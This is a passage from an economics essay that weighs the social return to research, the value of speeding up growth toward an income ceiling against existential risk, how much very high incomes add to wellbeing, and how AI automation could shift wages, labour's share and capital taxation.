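where $g_A$ is the productivity growth due to research and $s$ is the share of output spent on it. Studies that compare the research spending of particular firms, industries or countries with their later productivity usually find 30% to 130%. Even the private return, which counts only the innovator's own gain, is typically 20% to 30%.

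Davidson considers three explanations for why the estimate is lower than the returns found in the studies. The estimate may be too low. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and attributing all productivity growth to research would raise the return to 43%. The studies may also overstate the return, because firms that spend heavily on research often invest heavily in other things too, or because economists may have studied unusually profitable industries.

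The third explanation is that Davidson assumes nobody forgets an idea once it is found, while many studies assume that the stock of research loses value quickly. One well-known study that finds a return of 55% writes off 15% of the stock each year. Without the write-off, its stock would be about three times as large, and its return per dollar would fall to about 18%. The same change would lower the return in a study with a 5% write-off from 100% to 67%.

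The higher estimates of the return to research could put it above cash, reversing Davidson's ranking, but ordinary research would still fall short of the best grants. If the benefit of research started higher than in Davidson's model but faded at the same rate, its value would rise in proportion to the return. A return of 29% would make research as valuable as giving cash to the very poor. A return of 130% would make it worth about 450X, still less than half of the funder's minimum.

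Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, provide the method that Davidson adapted, and their results look far more favourable. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. The economy reaches every later level of income a year late. If growth is $g$, the discount rate is $r$ and research costs a share $s$ of output, each dollar of research brings benefits of

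$$\frac{g/r}{s} = \frac{1.8\%/5\%}{2.7\%} \approx \$13.3$$

The discount rate at which benefits would only just equal costs is 67%. Jones and Summers then test how far this result could fall:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Research shares the credit with businesses' net investment | $5.3 |
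| Research shares the credit with all capital deepening | $4.0 |

"A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation" finds it hard to get a return below $4 per dollar spent on innovation, even with conservative assumptions. Official statistics may overstate inflation and so understate growth, and they leave out most of the value of longer lives. Correcting for these problems, or counting benefits to other countries, can raise the return above $20.

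A one-year pause in research delays the whole path of income, which is the reverse of advancing it. The resulting loss measures the average return on a year of research. An extra dollar of research spending may return less than this average, because researchers duplicate each other's work and use up easy ideas. Jones and Summers estimate that it still returns $3.7 to $11.4, depending on how much past discoveries help later ones.

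Those estimates use a ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ of 0.9, much higher than the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' data, because Jones and Summers assume that research effort has grown only as fast as the US labour force. But the lower ratio doesn't change the result much. Putting Davidson's $\lambda$ and $\beta$ into their formula gives about $5.6 per dollar. At a discount rate of 5%, most of the value comes from the first few decades, before much of the gain has faded.

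Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because they value benefits differently. Jones and Summers count every dollar equally, while Davidson gives more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. A benefit of $13.3 for people on $50,000 a year is worth 13X, much less than the 100X from giving one dollar to somebody on $500. A government choosing between research and tax cuts has good reason to use Jones and Summers's measure. A philanthropist who could give the money to the very poor would need a higher return from research to justify funding it.

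### Valuing the example path

The example path gives a rough idea of how much a singularity could add. The calculation below is illustrative because it assumes that the path will happen, that later research responds fully, and that spending 1% of output advances the path by half a year.

The alternative is for everyone to consume the money. That raises incomes by 1% for a year, which is worth about 0.01 units per person under either utility function. Without discounting, the value of the advance under log utility is

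$$\frac{0.5 \times \ln 1000}{0.01} \approx 345$$

times as much. To add discounting, use the fact that income on this path is $1/(1-t/100)$ until it reaches the ceiling after 99.9 years. Log utility then rises at a rate of $1/(100-t)$ a year, and the value is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.01}\int_0^{99.9}\frac{e^{-rt}}{100-t}\,dt$$

For $\gamma = 2$, utility is $1 - 1/x$, which on this path is simply $t/100$. It rises by 0.01 a year in a straight line, so the value is

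$$\frac{0.5}{0.01}\int_0^{99.9}0.01\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

| Discount rate | Log utility | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 345 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 290 | 45 |
| 2% | 72 | 22 |

Under log utility, two thirds of the gain comes in the final ten years of the path, compared with only a tenth when $\gamma = 2$. Discounting reduces later gains more, so a 2% discount rate removes about four fifths of the value under log utility and just over half when $\gamma = 2$.

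The undiscounted log-utility value of 345 is far above the 22 in Davidson's simplified main estimate, mostly because later research can respond. If growth accelerated in the same way but later research were fixed, the gain would fade as in the earlier table, and the value would be 15, less than in a future where growth fades.

The cost of the advance matters almost as much. The half-year figure assumes that a year's progress requires only research spending, at 2% of output. Including the capital needed to use new ideas, as Jones and Summers do in their most cautious case, raises the cost to 9% of output. Ord suggests that advancing every kind of progress by a year, including social and moral progress, might take about a year's work by everyone alive. The next table applies these alternatives to the undiscounted log-utility value. The last column multiplies by five to convert to Davidson's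 units.

| What it takes to advance the path | Advance bought by 1% of output | Value relative to consuming the money | In Davidson's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research alone | 6 months | 345 | about 1,700X |
| Research, with Davidson's corrections for duplication (0.75) and credit (0.4) | 8 weeks | 104 | about 520X |
| Research and new capital | 6 weeks | 77 | about 380X |
| Everything people do | 4 days | 7 | about 35X |

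Only the first row passes the funder's minimum of 1,000X. The middle rows are far better than giving cash to the very poor, and the last row falls below Davidson's main estimate. All of these values would be proportionally lower if income had only a small chance of following such a path.

### If the end also comes sooner

The formula for an advance relied on a fixed end date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord, asks what happens if humanity's end also comes $\tau$ years sooner. Humanity still skips $\tau$ years at today's level, but no longer gets the extra years at the final level. The gain becomes a loss:

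$$\int_{\tau}^{T} u(t)\,dt - \int_0^T u(t)\,dt \approx -\tau\,u(0)$$

People reach the good years sooner, but have no more of them, and they lose a period that was already worth living through.

Which case applies depends on what ends humanity. Human progress doesn't affect when the Sun will burn out, or when an asteroid might strike or a supervolcano erupt. But if people eventually exhaust some vital resource, or invent a weapon that inevitably destroys them, faster progress brings the end forward. The essay doesn't say which is more likely. It objects that arguments for progress almost never address this question, although the answer determines whether faster progress is good or bad.

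Historical evidence can't resolve this objection. Two centuries of rising living standards show that progress has improved people's lives so far, but they don't show whether it has also brought the end of humanity closer.

To measure how much is at stake on the example path, we must set zero wellbeing at the level where a life is no better than no life at all. Setting today's utility to zero was harmless for comparing incomes, but here it would wrongly make the lost half-year worthless. For illustration, we assume that a year of life today is worth 3 units, or about as much as three years' income.

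| | Log utility | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half-year advance, end date fixed | +345 | +50 |
| Half-year advance, end also half a year sooner | −150 | −150 |
| Chance of the second case at which the advance is worth nothing | 70% | 25% |

Under log utility, the advance is worth having unless the end date is more than 70% likely to move with progress. With $\gamma = 2$, a 25% chance cancels the benefit, because extra income adds little to the value of being alive. The last row also applies if the end date is certain to move, but by only 70% or 25% of the advance.

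Discounting can hide the loss that occurs if progress also brings the end of the future closer. Suppose the future would last 1,000 years, but faster progress makes it end half a year earlier. At a discount rate of 0.2%, losing that half-year lowers the log-utility value from 290 to about 225. At 2%, the effect is negligible. Forethought's essay objects that an argument for progress that depends on a discount rate is really an argument from impatience. That objection is fair if the rate reflects a preference for earlier benefits. Davidson's 0.2% instead represents the chance that the benefits never arrive, but keeping the rate constant assumes that progress doesn't change that chance.

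As a possible exception, Ord notes that an advance can be worthwhile if it lets humanity skip the risks it would have faced during those $\tau$ years, even though all later dangers come sooner. Advancing some kinds of progress more than others could also change how long humanity lasts, but that is not an argument for speeding up progress in general.

### Speed, safety and the very long run

If income stops at a ceiling, an advance does nothing for people in the distant future, even with a fixed end date. On the example path, everyone alive after year 100 has 1,000 times today's income whether or not the advance happened. The entire gain goes to people living in the next hundred years. Similarly, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have greatly benefited people in the nineteenth century, but their descendants would eventually have reached the same income without it.

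*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) shows how much could be gained by advancing technology sooner, and why reducing existential risk may be worth more. If humanity eventually settles the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay loses at least ten trillion potential human lives, and perhaps $10^{29}$ if computers can run human minds. Taken alone, this seems to make faster technology the most valuable cause.

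A delay loses only the years it lasts, rather than the whole future, as extinction would. If the future lasts $T$ years at a roughly constant level of welfare, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $0.01T$ years at that level. With a billion years ahead, that is 10 million years, which is how Bostrom concludes that such a reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

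The same reasoning applies to the half-year advance. If humanity has a million years ahead at the ceiling, half a year is one two-millionth of the total. An equally expensive project that reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in two million would do more good.

This comparison gives full weight to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom also considers a view that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. Speed matters much more on that view, because people alive today can benefit from a distant technology only if it arrives before they die. Safety still matters, but they would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

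### The case for putting growth first

Tyler Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from taking the future seriously. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues for a society built on prosperity and individual liberty, with sustainable economic growth as a leading goal. In an earlier law review article, he argues that greater concern for the distant future makes growth, markets and new technology more desirable. A high discount rate favours relieving suffering now, because the benefits of a better growth policy may take decades to appear.

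The example path partly supports this. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.2% makes the advance four times as valuable under log utility. Lowering it further to zero adds less than a fifth to its value, because the ceiling limits what growth can add. The value of preventing extinction has no such limit and keeps rising the longer the future lasts.

Cowen's argument is strongest if policy can raise the growth rate permanently. Growth of 2.1% instead of 2% would make people about 65% richer after 500 years, while a single year of faster growth would leave them at most 0.1% richer. Davidson doubts that research funding can raise the growth rate permanently, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, even a permanent increase in research spending speeds up growth only temporarily. According to Davidson, Cowen replies that even some chance of a permanent increase in growth makes the expected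 benefit very large.

A ceiling on income weakens that reply too. If the whole example path ran 1% faster, income would reach its ceiling a year sooner, and the gain would be 5.9 units per person. This is slightly less than the 6.9 units from moving the whole path forward by a year, because the faster path takes a century to get a full year ahead.

Ord also argues that when a discovery is bound to happen anyway, making it early is worth only the years gained, however much it speeds up growth afterwards. Lasting speed-ups have probably happened, such as the one from the invention of farming, but people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world. If one group hadn't done it, another soon would have.

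Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate about Cowen's book, describes his argument as a case for both long-term growth and the stability of civilisation. Because Cowen also values stability, his disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it first appears, and is mostly about whether faster growth makes civilisation safer or more fragile.

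## How much very high incomes add to wellbeing

The value of moving the example path forward fell from 345 to 50 when gamma rose from 1 to 2. Economists estimate gamma by asking people how they feel, or by inferring from people's choices how much extra money is worth to them. Most of this evidence fits log utility (gamma = 1) fairly well over the incomes people have today. A thousandfold rise in income goes far beyond that range, and it might also bring new products and longer lives.

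### Happiness surveys

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their joint paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), concluded that both patterns were real.

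For the least happy 15% of people, happiness rises with income up to about $100,000, after which the slope falls by about four fifths. Their remaining misery may come from bereavement, depression or other problems that money does little to relieve. For people in the middle, happiness keeps rising in line with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest 30% it seems to rise faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton missed this because they used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people with high incomes already gave the happiest answers, so the questions could detect a fall in misery but not a further rise in happiness.

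*Money and Happiness* (2024), also by Killingsworth, added two groups of wealthy people and found that they were substantially happier than the general sample.

| Study | Sample | Highest incomes or wealth | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Deaton | 450,000 US survey responses | $120,000 a year or more | yes, by $90,000 |
| Killingsworth (2021) | 33,391 employed US adults | well above $200,000 a year | none on average |
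| Killingsworth and colleagues | the same data | the same | only for the least happy 15–20% |
| *Money and Happiness* | 33,269 people, plus 2,129 and 49 wealthy people | millions of dollars in wealth | none |

The steady slope is evidence for log utility. Under log utility, a third of the total gain from raising income from $15,000 to $250,000 comes above $100,000. With $\gamma = 1.5$ it would be about a fifth, and with $\gamma = 2$ a tenth. So if $\gamma$ were 2 and people used the happiness scale evenly, average happiness would clearly flatten at high incomes, and it doesn't.

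The effect is small, though. Killingsworth and colleagues report that median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between those two incomes. If the same slope continued, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income affects happiness about as much as a weekend does, and less than a third as much as a headache.

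That is far from lives "unimaginably happy" by today's standard. It doesn't affect the comparison between research and cash because, as Davidson notes, multiplying every gain in log utility by the same constant leaves the result unchanged. It does matter when comparing higher income with something else, such as a longer life.

### When everyone gets richer

These surveys compare richer and poorer people at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of having more than other people. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute income and higher relative income both weaken negative emotions, but only higher relative income improves positive emotions. If that is right, growth that raises everyone's income would reduce negative emotions without adding much to positive ones.

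A simple way to include comparison is to write a person's utility as

$$u = \ln c - \kappa \ln \bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is average income and $\kappa$ is the strength of the comparison. When everyone's income rises a thousandfold, each person gains $(1-\kappa)\ln 1000$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, that is 3.5 units instead of 6.9.

The advance would still be worth 345 times as much as consuming the money, because both are general rises in income in that calculation, and people's comparisons of their incomes with others' halve both gains. Such comparisons do weaken the case for growth relative to projects that save or extend lives.

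People may also get used to higher incomes. In the extreme case, wellbeing depends only on how fast income is growing. People on the example path would then be happiest in the last few years of the acceleration, and once income reached its ceiling they would be slightly worse off than today, because growth would have stopped.

The little direct evidence available suggests that people don't adapt completely to having more money. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average in a lottery. The winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win, but two years later their wellbeing had improved slightly. The study doesn't isolate the effect of money itself, because the winners had also become richer than their neighbours.

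People may also judge their incomes against their expectations. Hajek and König (2019), in *Not Getting What You Want*, followed Germans from 2005 to 2013 and measured the gap between their incomes and the incomes they thought fair. If people's idea of a fair income rises as fast as their actual income, growth won't close the gap.

### What choices imply about gamma

Choices about risk usually suggest a high $\gamma$. Suppose a job pays either $50,000 or $100,000 a year with equal probability. Someone with $\gamma = 1$ would trade this for a guaranteed salary of as little as $70,700, someone with $\gamma = 2$ for $66,700, and someone with $\gamma = 10$ for only $54,000. Investors seem very cautious by this measure. If stocks return six percentage points more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 16 points, an investor who puts only half of their savings into stocks behaves as if $\gamma$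 were about 5.

Choices about saving suggest a much lower figure. In the standard model, the interest rate $r$ has to compensate people for their impatience $\rho$ and for the falling value of extra income as they get richer:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, assume impatience of 1% a year and put the average US interest rate since 1940 at 0.9% after inflation. With consumption growth of 2%, this implies a gamma of about zero. An interest rate three points higher would imply about 1.5.

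Changes in working hours as wages rise give evidence about $\gamma$. With a higher wage, each hour earns more, but each extra dollar is worth less. At $\gamma = 1$ these effects cancel and people work the same hours as wages rise, while above 1 they work less. Working hours in rich countries have fallen over the past century, though by much less than wages have risen, which suggests that $\gamma$ is somewhat above 1. This is only a rough guide, because pensions, taxes and family life also changed over that period.

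Economists can also look at what people pay to reduce their risk of death. They express the answer as the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, which means that a typical person would pay $1,370 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. As Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, explains, the value of one year of life is that year's utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. It follows that when income rises by 1%, the value of a year of life rises by

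$$\eta = \gamma + \frac{1}{v}$$

percent, where $v$ is the value of a year of life measured in years of income. Trammell and Jones report that reviews of the evidence put $\eta$ between 0.7 and 1.5. With $v = 3$, as assumed earlier, gamma is between about 0.4 and 1.2. The formula also explains the starting point of Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so that richer societies put safety ahead of further growth.

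Apart from choices about risk, the evidence points to a gamma between about 0 and 1.5. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* describes several explanations for why choices about risk and saving imply such different values of gamma. An investor weighing a risk imagines suddenly becoming richer in today's world, while a saver imagines being richer in a future where other people are richer too, the saver has developed more expensive tastes, and there are more things to buy. Each of these differences would make extra money more useful in the future than to an equally rich person today.

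### Far beyond the data

The differences between these estimates matter more as income rises.

| Income, as a multiple of today's | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.94 | 0.999 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2 | 1 |

The highest figure for the gain in wellbeing is about 40% above the lowest when income doubles, but seven times the lowest when income rises a thousandfold. Even a gamma of 1.5, the top of the range estimated from saving, makes the gain from a thousandfold rise more than 70% smaller than under log utility.

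No society has had an average income 100 times today's. According to ZME Science's *Money does buy happiness*, the survey data that Killingsworth and colleagues analysed stop at about $500,000 a year. That is 22 times the world average of about $23,000. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to that point and has a gamma of 2 above it. The survey results would be the same as they are now, but a thousandfold rise from today's average income would add 4.1 units of utility, instead of the 6.9 it would add if utility were logarithmic throughout.

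The wealthy samples extend the range of incomes less than one might expect. ZME Science gives their median net worth as $3 million to $7.9 million. A 4% return on that is about $120,000 to $320,000 a year, which is within the range of the ordinary survey. The group of 49 is probably the one Donnelly and colleagues describe, from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. Each was worth more than $125 million, enough for an income over 200 times today's world average. They were somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas, but they were also far richer than nearly everyone around them, so the comparison can't show what life would be like if everyone were that rich.

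### More things to buy

The analysis so far has treated utility as depending only on income, which may miss some of the value of new inventions, as Davidson suspected. One test is to imagine choosing between a typical 2020 income, spent on 2020 goods, and a higher income that could buy only 1990 goods. Someone who would need five times the income to accept the 1990 goods has gained far more from new products than official statistics are likely to show.

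Over longer periods, perhaps no amount of money would be enough. Trammell and Jones give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when there were no antibiotics to buy.

Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each additional horse adds less to wellbeing, and that wellbeing never rises above some limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Status doesn't explain this, because the comparison still seems to hold if everyone in the horse society gets the same increase in horses.

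In Trammell's model, people spread total consumption $c$ evenly over $L$ different products. With $\gamma = 2$ for each product, utility is

$$U = L\left(1 - \frac{L}{c}\right)$$

and can never exceed $L$. Start with $L = 1$ and $c = 10$, which gives utility of 0.9. If consumption rises a thousandfold and products stay the same, utility rises only to 1. If there are also ten times as many products, it rises to 10, and with 100 times as many it rises to 99.

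Only products that do something new count towards $L$. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't count, because people could already buy two loaves.

The model also helps to reconcile choices about risk and saving. If the range of products grows at rate $g_L$, the saving equation becomes

$$r = \rho + \gamma(g - g_L)$$

With an interest rate of 3%, impatience of 1% and consumption growth of 2%, the standard equation gives $\gamma = 1$. If the range of products also grows by 1% a year, the same interest rate implies $\gamma = 2$. People could therefore save as if they had log utility even though the benefit of buying more of today's goods has an upper limit.

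How much a thousandfold rise in income would improve wellbeing depends partly on where the growth comes from. If the growth came mostly from machines making more of today's goods, it might add little for people who already have plenty. Research that creates new products could do more good even if it raised measured income by less.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows that better products can reduce measured growth. In one example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People gradually shift their spending to quartets, so measured growth falls towards 1%, although they have as much food as before and music as well.

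Trammell also notes that 25 years of 30% growth would raise output roughly a thousandfold, close to the example's ceiling, and admits having no idea how people would then weigh more variety against larger quantities.

### Steady growth without exponential abundance

Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that measured income can grow exponentially forever without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or number of goods. In the model, a constant number of new goods appears each year. Firms improve each good quickly at first and then more slowly, while consumers move their spending to newer ones. Statisticians calculate growth by weighting each good by how much people spend on it, so goods that are still improving always get the most weight.

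With one set of Horii's parameters, productivity in making a good grows by 4% a year when the good is new, 2.9% when it is a century old and 0.8% when it is a millennium old. Measured growth for the whole economy stays at 2% a year.

Wellbeing in this model eventually rises by the same amount each year, because each new good adds a limited benefit. Measured income rises by the same percentage each year, so wellbeing rises in line with its logarithm. Log utility can therefore describe the benefits of long-run growth well even if gamma for each good is above 1. But this depends on new goods arriving as income grows. If income rose a thousandfold in a century instead of the 350 years it takes at 2% growth, and new goods kept appearing at the old rate, wellbeing would rise by less than log utility predicts.

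The gains are much larger when converted into money. With the same parameters, in less than 200 years people would be better off than anyone could be with unlimited money but only today's goods to buy. The gain measured in money therefore becomes infinite, even though output stays finite.

Measured growth can also overstate how much people benefit. In another version of the model, people prefer newer goods only because tastes change, as in fashion. Measured income still grows, but utility eventually stays constant.

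Trammell and Jones try to find out from US data how much wellbeing has really grown. Lifetime utility equals the value of a statistical life multiplied by the utility of an extra dollar. Nobody can observe the second quantity, but the saving model implies that it changes at a yearly rate of $\rho - i$, where $i$ is the interest rate. This gives

$$g_W = g_{VSL} + \rho - i$$

for the growth rate of lifetime utility. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life rose by 6.0% a year before inflation and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With impatience of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. Standard calculations based on consumption give only about a doubling.

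If this is right, new and better goods have greatly raised the upper limit on wellbeing. But the same data imply that lifetime utility has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. The result also depends heavily on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940 if they use a rate four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt. The method is promising, but we can't yet use it to determine how much growth is worth.

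### Longer and healthier lives

Some of the greatest benefits of research never appear as higher income. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that the rise in US life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million to each person. A permanent 1% reduction in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion. Jones and Klenow built a measure of living standards that includes leisure, inequality and mortality as well as consumption, and found that mortality made the biggest difference to how countries compare.

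Longer lives matter most if extra income quickly loses its value. Suppose again that a year of life today is worth 3 units. With $\gamma = 2$, a thousandfold rise in income makes each year worth 4, which adds as much to lifetime wellbeing as living a third longer at today's income. Under log utility ($\gamma = 1$), each year becomes worth 9.9, and people would have to live 3.3 times as long at today's income to gain as much. Medical research that extended healthy life by a few decades could therefore be worth about as much as all the income growth on the example path if $\gamma = 2$, but far less than that growth if $\gamma = 1$.

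## Who would receive the gains

The welfare calculations so far have assumed that everybody's income rises by the same percentage. This has been fairly close to true in rich countries, because labour's share of income (the fraction of output paid as wages) has stayed roughly constant, so wages have grown about as fast as output. Machines that can do people's work would break that link, and output could then grow rapidly while most people gained little.

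### Why labour's share falls and wages may not

Trammell and Korinek begin with machines that can replace workers perfectly:

$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $A$ is what each machine produces and $B$ is what each worker produces. An extra worker adds $B$ to output however many machines there are, so the wage stays at $B$. As machines multiply, labour's share of output, $BL/(AK+BL)$, falls towards zero. Workers become no poorer, but all the growth goes to the owners of the machines.

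Wages do better if machines are good but imperfect substitutes, with the substitution parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Abundant machines then make each worker slightly more useful. If workers' own productivity stays the same,

$$\text{wage} \propto Y^{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{labour's share} \propto Y^{-\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold, although labour's share falls by nine tenths. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Immigrants with the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. Immigrants with different skills raise the total wages of existing workers, though those in the jobs the immigrants do best may earn less.

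Wages can fall if machines compete with workers for another input, such as land. Suppose landowners always receive 5% of income and new technology improves only the machines. The wage is then proportional to $Y^{1-\rho/0.95}$, so it rises only if $\rho$ is below 0.95. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages fall towards zero, because more and more machines share the same land and an extra worker adds less and less output.

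Workers may also lose their tools. Suppose that some capital consists of robots that produce goods on their own, and the rest is equipment for workers. As robots improve, investors move money out of equipment until both earn the same return. Workers then have less to work with, and

$$\text{wage} \propto B\,A^{-\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income in the part of the economy that still uses workers. With $\alpha = 1/3$, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. Wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' does.

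Moderate falls in labour's share have probably helped workers so far. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They also estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. In the calibrated model of AI in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages also rise while labour's share falls, because output grows faster than wages. But evidence from economies where workers still receive most of the income is a weak guide to an economy where they receive 1%.

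### When automation outruns investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages might change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another.

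Automation helps workers at first, because they can leave the automated tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest. As the remaining tasks dwindle, workers crowd into them until labour is no longer scarce. Some must then return to tasks that machines also do, where they can be paid no more than it would cost to use a machine. In the simulation, machines start out doing 61% of tasks. If capital never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of them. Wages can therefore collapse well before full automation. Investment delays the collapse by supplying more machines for workers to complement.

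| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

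After wages collapse in the two AGI scenarios, they stay flat while output grows by 18% a year. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the final wage is about 36% of its starting level. That figure is not a forecast because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, a model with different parameters could fit today's economy equally well and imply a much higher final wage.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as that rate is no more than 9% a year. Above 9%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18%, wages collapse. A government that cared only about wages would therefore slow automation, starting around year 14 in the baseline AGI scenario. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but output would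 eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

Automating research improves the outlook for workers in an extension of the model, because AI then also speeds up technological progress, which makes workers as well as machines more productive. When output reaches a singularity, wages do too, even though labour's share of income falls. This result would not hold if the new technology improved only the machines. A fixed resource worsens the outlook for workers. If 10% of income goes to such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they don't combine them in one model.

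Wages can also vary widely around the average. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable workers earns ever higher wages, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

### A hundredfold rise in output

Suppose output per person rises from 1 to 100 while labour's share falls from 60% to 1%. Wages per person then rise from 0.6 to 1, a factor of about 1.7, and capital income per person rises from 0.4 to 99, a factor of about 250. This fall in labour's share corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.89 in the formula for imperfect substitutes.

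The effect on welfare depends on who owns the capital. In this example, everyone earns the same wage and a tenth of the population owns all the capital. Before the change, each owner has an income of 4.6 and each other person has an income of 0.6. The table shows incomes after the change and the average gain per person in log utility, assuming that taxes don't affect output.

| Policy | Income of the 90% | Income of the owners | Average gain |
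|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 1 | 991 | 1.0 |
| 10% tax on capital income, shared equally | 10.9 | 902 | 3.1 |
| 50% tax on capital income, shared equally | 50.5 | 546 | 4.5 |
| Equal ownership | 100 | 100 | 4.9 |

If everyone's income had risen a hundredfold, as the earlier calculations assumed, the welfare gain would have been 4.6. Concentrated ownership reduces that gain by almost four fifths. A 10% tax more than triples the remaining gain and costs each owner less than a tenth of their income.

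The amount of redistribution needed depends on the utility function. Under log utility, the 10% tax achieves 64% of the gain from equal ownership. With $\gamma = 2$ it achieves 95%, because most of the benefit comes from lifting people out of low incomes. So if extra income quickly loses its value, growth does less good overall, but a small transfer is enough to achieve nearly all of that good.

### Taxing or sharing the machines

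Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue for a highly progressive global tax on capital. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to rise further, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is no use for running AI or building robots.

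They also expect the gap to keep widening. In the past, accumulating capital made capital less valuable and labour more valuable, which limited inequality. That effect disappears once machines no longer need workers. Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. If one fortune grows two percentage points a year faster than another, the ratio between them increases about sevenfold in a century.

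Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found it hard to keep track of everything this argument depends on, including how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax, and whether countries can coordinate. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects to the argument's unstated assumptions, including the assumption that people will survive and keep their property in a world transformed by AI.

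Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that taxes on wages will stop raising much revenue, but they would rely on different taxes at first. In the hundredfold example, even taking all wages would raise only 1% of output. They prefer a tax on consumption, together with heavy taxes on profits above the normal return on capital, which is the return investors need before they will invest. They want to avoid taxing the normal return itself because that discourages investment. Taxes on AI capital would become the main tool only later, if AI systems began to use most resources for purposes that never lead to human consumption. In a simple version of that case, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals people's discount rate, or about 4%.

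Under log utility, the case for some redistribution is strong even if capital taxes do a lot of harm to investment. In the hundredfold example, a 10% tax on capital income would be worth having unless it made everybody's income more than 88% lower than it would otherwise have been. If the tax slowed growth by two percentage points a year, incomes would take about a century to fall that far behind. The choice between a capital income tax and a consumption tax matters more for the concentration of wealth, and of the power that comes with it, because the biggest savers pay a consumption tax only when they spend.

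Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask which policies would keep working after full automation. They expect almost all income to go eventually to physical capital such as chips and robots, because AI software can be copied until it runs short of hardware. A tax on the use of AI models would therefore help at first and then fade into irrelevance. They favour two policies:

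- a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, with money from taxes on capital;
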